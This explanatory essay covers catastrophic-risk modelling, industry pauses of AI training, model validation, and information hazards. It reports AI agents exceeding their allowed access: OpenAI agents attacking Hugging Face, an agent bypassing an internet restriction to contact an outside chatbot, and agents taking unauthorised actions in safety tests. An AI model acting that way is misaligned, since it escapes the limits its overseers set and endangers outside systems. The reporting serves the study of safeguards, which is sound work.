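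Bengio and colleagues also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, so people may struggle to check whether the oversight works. They point out that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. More research wouldn't help with such incidents unless companies also had stronger incentives to apply what they already know.

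### The pauses of 2026

A pause stops a developer from running or training a system until better safeguards are in place. The system can't adapt to the pause while it isn't running. But the pause covers only that developer, and the danger may return when work resumes.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for its latest models. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

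OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after the large run restarted. On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to earlier incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

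Three days after that announcement, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks.

The September incident suggests that the safeguards OpenAI added in August were not enough. But the incident was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI stopped the run, so the August pause may have helped. Nobody can tell from one company's experience what would have happened without the pause.

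Competition makes pauses difficult to sustain. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment so that it would pause for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to Bostrom's Type 2a, in which each powerful actor has an incentive to continue even if stopping would make them all safer. While OpenAI's September pause was in force, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon.

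The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for the industry to pace its progress. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive wanted companies to coordinate and governments to cooperate. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns. Unless an agreement covers every leading developer, a pause mainly reduces the risk from the pausing company's systems.

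### Choosing between two measures

Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures against a viral pandemic (all figures here are invented). Without either measure, the pandemic has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year and would kill a million people, so the expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. Worldwide screening of DNA synthesis orders would stop 80 per cent of attempts by groups that have to place such orders. A faster medical response would prevent 40 per cent of the deaths, unless the attacker designed the virus to defeat it.

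The table gives the expected deaths per year if all the risk came from one kind of agent.

| Agent | Screening | Faster response |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups that have to order DNA and don't adapt | 200 | 600 |
| The same groups, if half find a way round screening | 600 | 600 |
| A laboratory that has an accident | 1,000 | 600 |
| A state that designs the virus to resist treatment | 1,000 | 900 |

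Screening is clearly better against small groups that don't adapt, but useless against an accident. Against the state, the faster response is slightly better, but neither measure reduces the risk much, so the government should look for a third, such as a treaty with inspections or a threat of retaliation.

The government may not know which agent it faces. Let s be the share of the risk that comes from small groups, with accidents making up the rest, and let r be the proportion of those groups that find a way round screening. Screening is the better choice if

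0.8 × s × (1 − r) > 0.4

If small groups pose 70 per cent of the risk and never adapt, the left side is 0.56 and screening is better. If they pose all of the risk but 40 per cent of them adapt, the left side is 0.48 and screening is still better. But if they pose 70 per cent of the risk and 40 per cent of them adapt, the left side falls to about 0.34 and the faster response is better. An analyst who tested each assumption separately would have recommended screening both times.

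The value of a second measure also depends on the first. Against small groups that don't adapt, the faster response would save 400 lives a year on its own, but only 80 once screening had cut the expected loss to 200. Against accidents, it would save 400 with or without screening. A government that already screens DNA orders therefore has more reason to fund the faster medical response next if it is worried about laboratory accidents than if it is worried about cults.

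## Checking the analysis and deciding what to publish

A government that pays for DNA screening because of an analyst's figures will want to know whether those figures are reliable. Insurers can check a flood-risk model against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, and that waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model. Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants thought validation, which means showing that a model describes the real world well enough for its purpose, was among the least developed parts of the field. They could not settle which standards of validation are both achievable and good enough to justify using a model.

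### Testing parts of a model

An analyst can backtest a model by comparing its predictions with smaller events that have already happened. For example, the analyst might build a model of ransomware from records up to 2023, then compare its predictions for 2024 and 2025 with the recorded losses. Workshop participants warned that sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did. If one database puts a year's losses at $8 million and another at $40 million, a prediction of $18 million is more than twice the first figure and less than half the second.

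Predicting small events well also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of large ones. Suppose an epidemic killing 10,000 people happens once a decade, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes an epidemic ten times rarer. An epidemic killing a million people would then happen about once in 1,000 years. If each tenfold increase made epidemics only five times rarer, it would happen about once in 250 years, and if 20 times rarer, about once in 4,000. A short record of small epidemics might fit all three patterns about equally well.

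Experiments can check single steps of a risk model. Before their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues expected nearly three times as many beginners to finish the central tasks without a chatbot as actually did. A risk model that used their estimate would have overstated the success rate at that step by the same factor. Jackson and colleagues call this kind of check partial validation and consider it underexplored.

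Analysts can also vary a model's inputs and see how the result changes. If a tenfold change in one input hardly affects the result, an error in that input doesn't matter much. A related method uses Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs according to how much each contributed. If the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least consistent. But a model of terrorism that left out incompetence could pass both tests and still overestimate the threat from a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

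### Calibrating the experts

Where data run out, the numbers have to come from experts. An expert is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 per cent of the events to which she gives a 20 per cent chance actually happen. Analysts can test this with questions whose answers they already know or soon will. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the expert's probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that two out of ten events happen. An expert who gave all ten a 20 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. One who gave 70 per cent to the two that happened and 10 per cent to the others scores 0.026, because she could also tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

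The score is much less useful for catastrophes. If an attack doesn't happen, an expert who gave it a 1 per cent chance scores 0.0001, and an expert who gave it a one in 100,000 chance scores almost exactly zero. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 1,000, but their scores are practically the same. A good record on common events is a reason to think an expert is generally careful with probabilities, but it can't confirm her figure for a disaster.

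Workshop participants thought some generalists with excellent forecasting records might do as well as specialists on certain questions. They didn't know whether this would hold for technical questions, such as how much an AI system helps at one stage of a cyberattack. Using chatbots in place of experts raises a further problem, because a chatbot may share its design and blind spots with the system it is assessing.

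### Keeping track of assumptions

Jackson and colleagues consider it more manageable to keep a register that lists each of a model's assumptions, the evidence for it, and how confident the analysts are in it. Someone can then check which assumptions a new event has undermined. The table shows how three assumptions might have appeared in such a register.

| Assumption | Original basis | Later evidence against it |
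|---|---|---|
| Beginners can't learn to grow cells without a teacher | Experts' expectations | More than half of the internet-only group in the 2025 trial did so |
| AI agents can have open internet access during hacking tests | Experience with weaker models | Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in AISI's tests in July 2026 |
| Nobody uses violence in the name of ending all suffering | A 2023 review that found no group with this platform | The 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in California |

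The participants didn't agree on how often to update a model. Most thought that a fixed timetable was not enough by itself, and that important new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, should also prompt an update.

### Comparing independent models

Models that give different estimates of a risk can still support the same decision. Suppose that one model estimates the yearly loss from a type of cyberattack at $100 million and another estimates it at $10 million. In the first model, better backups would save $50 million and staff training would save $20 million. In the second, backups would save $4 million and training $1 million. Backups save more than training in both models, so a government choosing between the two can choose backups without knowing which model is right. But if the backups cost $30 million a year, they are worth buying only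 under the first model.

Workshop participants expected the field to need several models. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted best, and they can check them against new weather every day. Catastrophe modellers have no such record, so they would have to choose the weights by judgement. Agreement between models also means little if they rely on the same experts or leave out the same dangers. The participants noted that many models cover only some of the ways a disaster could happen, so their estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound may be enough to compare two defences, but it can't show that an AI system is safe.

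### Who should build and hold the models

Outside reviewers can find mistakes that the builders missed. For example, an outside committee noticed the faulty formula in the US government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment. Participants in the AI workshop said that an organisation should not sell its services to a developer and later audit that developer's model. Some wanted AI developers to be responsible for producing at least the basic risk model, which external evaluators would then check, challenge or extend using their own information. Jackson and colleagues also suggest research into assigning evaluators at random, which would stop a developer from picking a lenient one.

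The participants discussed a central body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which compares models from many independent teams. They noted that the IPCC works by consensus, so governments that prefer low estimates can put pressure on it, and that an AI body would face the same pressure from companies. Wide participation might make such a body more legitimate but slower to agree. Participants favoured sending incident reports to a neutral third party, as in the system NASA runs for aviation, which began because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

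The workshop left the design of these institutions open. The paper's account of the methods is an insider's view, since Jackson, Murray and Wisakanto each helped to develop one of them.

### Legal duties

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to model systemic risks from the most advanced models covered by the EU's AI Act (Measure 3.3). The code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on what qualifies. A regulator could therefore find it hard to show that a developer's risk modelling was inadequate.

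Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. This addresses the problem of developers assessing their own work, but auditors also need a standard to judge against. Until one exists, they may be able to check whether a developer followed its own procedures but not whether its risk estimate is sound. A yearly audit could also come too late if a developer releases several models between audits.

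### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

An analysis can pass all these checks and still address the wrong question. Cremer and Kemp make this complaint, among others, in *Democratising Risk* (2024, first posted in December 2021). They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which combines three beliefs: that enhanced successors to humanity could live better lives, that the best future contains the most wellbeing, and that an action's effects on the distant future can largely decide whether it is right.

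Under the original definition of existential risk, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people would accept this. They recommend studying what could kill people separately from the ethical question of which futures are worth having, and stating any moral assumptions openly.

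They also object that the field mostly examines one hazard at a time. The IPCC's method considers the hazard, how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what harm the response might do. Their example is a scheme to cool the planet with reflective particles. It might look fairly safe by itself, but if a war stopped the spraying for long enough, temperatures could rise very quickly.

Their third criticism is of probabilities that nobody can check. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. Cremer and Kemp can't see how anyone would evaluate that figure's accuracy, and complain that journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction. Such numbers cause more trouble when analysts multiply them by enormous stakes. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10³⁰ future lives comes to 10¹⁸ expected deaths, far more than the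 number of people alive. A guess about a remote possibility could therefore outweigh every other danger. Cremer and Kemp suggest requiring a minimum level of plausibility before a risk receives much attention.

Finally, they warn that the field's advice could do harm. Fear of extinction could help a government justify emergency powers. They cite a study of natural disasters in which greater use of such powers was associated with more deaths, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. They want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on proposals to reduce risk. They also want a more varied group of researchers.

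Critics replied in the comments on Cremer's forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. One thought the paper covered too much, often made claims without arguing for them, and ignored both the reasons for developing protective technologies first and the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. Cremer had also reported that senior scholars tried to stop publication for fear of offending funders. Several people who worked for those funders replied that they welcomed such criticism, and some offered to pay for more. Their replies are reassuring about the funders' intentions, but they don't show that researchers feel free to speak.

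The point about future generations is fair, since today's voters could accept a risk that falls mainly on their descendants. But experts can't consult people who don't exist yet either, so this doesn't give them a better claim to decide. Cremer and Kemp's argument that more diverse groups also make more accurate judgements is weaker, because it depends on the members knowing something about the question and making different mistakes. A citizens' assembly is well placed to decide whether mass surveillance is acceptable for the sake of safety, but it would still need specialists to estimate how often laboratories leak.

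### Information hazards

Even an accurate analysis may be dangerous to publish. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguishes several kinds, including:

- **Data hazard:** specific details create the risk, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is enough, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it.
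- **Attention hazard:** someone draws attention to facts or ideas that are already public.

An attacker has many ways to do harm and may not know which would work best. Experts who publicly discuss their country's greatest weakness help the attacker choose, even if every fact they mention is already in a library. Bostrom adds that clumsy secrecy can also draw attention to harmful information. In the 1980s the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, and it became a bestseller.

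In 2018 Torres argued that studying dangerous agents is both unavoidable and hazardous. It is unavoidable because, as Torres wrote in 2016, nobody can accurately estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the technologies alone. The hazards differ from those of weapons research because a study of motives rarely contains a blueprint but may introduce a reader to an argument for killing everyone. Two more of Bostrom's categories also apply. A template hazard comes from giving people a model to imitate, and an evocation hazard comes from a vivid description that stirs feelings a dry one would not. An analyst can reduce both by describing a killer's aims and mistakes plainly and leaving out his slogans.

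Bostrom accepts that research on existential risk might do more harm than good, though he hopes otherwise. He doesn't try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits. The commenters on Cremer's post disagreed about what should be withheld. One wrote that "Ideas should be argued against, not suppressed", and another asked whether this included instructions for making untraceable poisons. A third replied that instructions are different from arguments. This is close to Bostrom's distinction between data and ideas, and it matters because people can't refute a correct blueprint the way they can refute a bad argument.

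### The cost of secrecy

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Early press reports got the main motive for the Hugging Face attack wrong, and correcting them took outside investigators with access to OpenAI's records. Secrecy hurts defenders too, because a hospital, for example, can't prepare for an attack that nobody has told it about.

Cremer and Kemp argue that American nuclear secrecy did much to weaken democratic control of the military, and that its success in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is doubtful. The second point is hard to be sure of because nobody knows how many more countries would have built bombs if the designs had been public. In *Surviving a technological future*, Callaghan (2018) goes further and identifies openness in technological discovery as key to surviving dangerous technologies. That paper is theoretical and offers propositions for others to test.

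People may also call information hazardous because it is embarrassing. A developer could use the label to hide an unflattering risk estimate. In a post, Cremer asks the effective altruism movement to "stop classifying everything as info hazards". Fear of lawsuits is another reason to keep quiet, so some workshop participants suggested safe-harbour rules to protect people who report a risk in good faith before anyone has fixed it.

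As a compromise, the participants supported tiered disclosure, in which the public would see a model's broad findings and trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and numbers. The participants thought a model's structure was often more useful to outsiders than its numbers, and less sensitive. A reviewer could have found the faulty formula in the bioterrorism assessment from the model's structure alone, but would also have needed the numbers to find a bad estimate by one of the assessment's experts.

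### One decision worked through

Suppose that a team studying the risk from small groups finds that 10 per cent of DNA suppliers don't screen their orders, and compiles a list of their names. The other suppliers catch 95 per cent of dangerous orders. (The case and all its figures are invented.) The team might divide its work like this:

| Part of the analysis | Main hazard | Who needs it | Decision |
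|---|---|---|---|
| The method, the assumptions and the overall risk as a range | Slight attention hazard | The public and other researchers | Publish in full |
| The fact that some suppliers don't screen | Attention hazard | Legislators | Publish |
| The suppliers' names | Data hazard | Regulators and the suppliers themselves | Share privately |
| The probability of success at each step | Attention hazard | Independent reviewers | Share under secure access |
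| A ranked account of the easiest routes for an attacker | Data and attention hazards | Nobody, because the estimate doesn't depend on it | Withhold |

The hardest decision is whether to publish the names. This example assumes that attackers place one dangerous order a year for five years. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 14.5 per cent chance of getting the order accepted. Once every supplier screens orders, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

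If the team tells nobody, the expected number of accepted orders is 5 × 0.145 = 0.725. If it tells the regulators, and they take two years to make every supplier screen, the number is

2 × 0.145 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.44

Publishing the names might put enough pressure on the suppliers to close the gap in one year, but during that year some attackers would use the list and be sure of success. If f is the share of attackers who would use it, the expected number is

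f + 0.145 × (1 − f) + 4 × 0.05 = 0.345 + 0.855f

Publishing is therefore better than telling the regulators only if fewer than about 11 per cent of attackers would use the list. The team can't measure that percentage, but it has good reason to think that people planning an attack would look for this information, so the team should tell the regulators first.

If the regulators do nothing, the expected number stays at 0.725, and publishing becomes the better choice as long as fewer than about 44 per cent of attackers would use the list. The team should therefore give the regulators a deadline and decide beforehand what it will do if they miss it. The threat of publication may persuade them to act.

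Other teams may have found the same names. If each team decides alone, the one least worried about attackers will probably publish first. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, and to avoid it the teams should agree on a deadline. They should also ask someone independent of them and the suppliers to review what they are withholding and why. Once every supplier screens its orders, the list is of little use to an attacker, and the teams can publish it so that other researchers can check their count.
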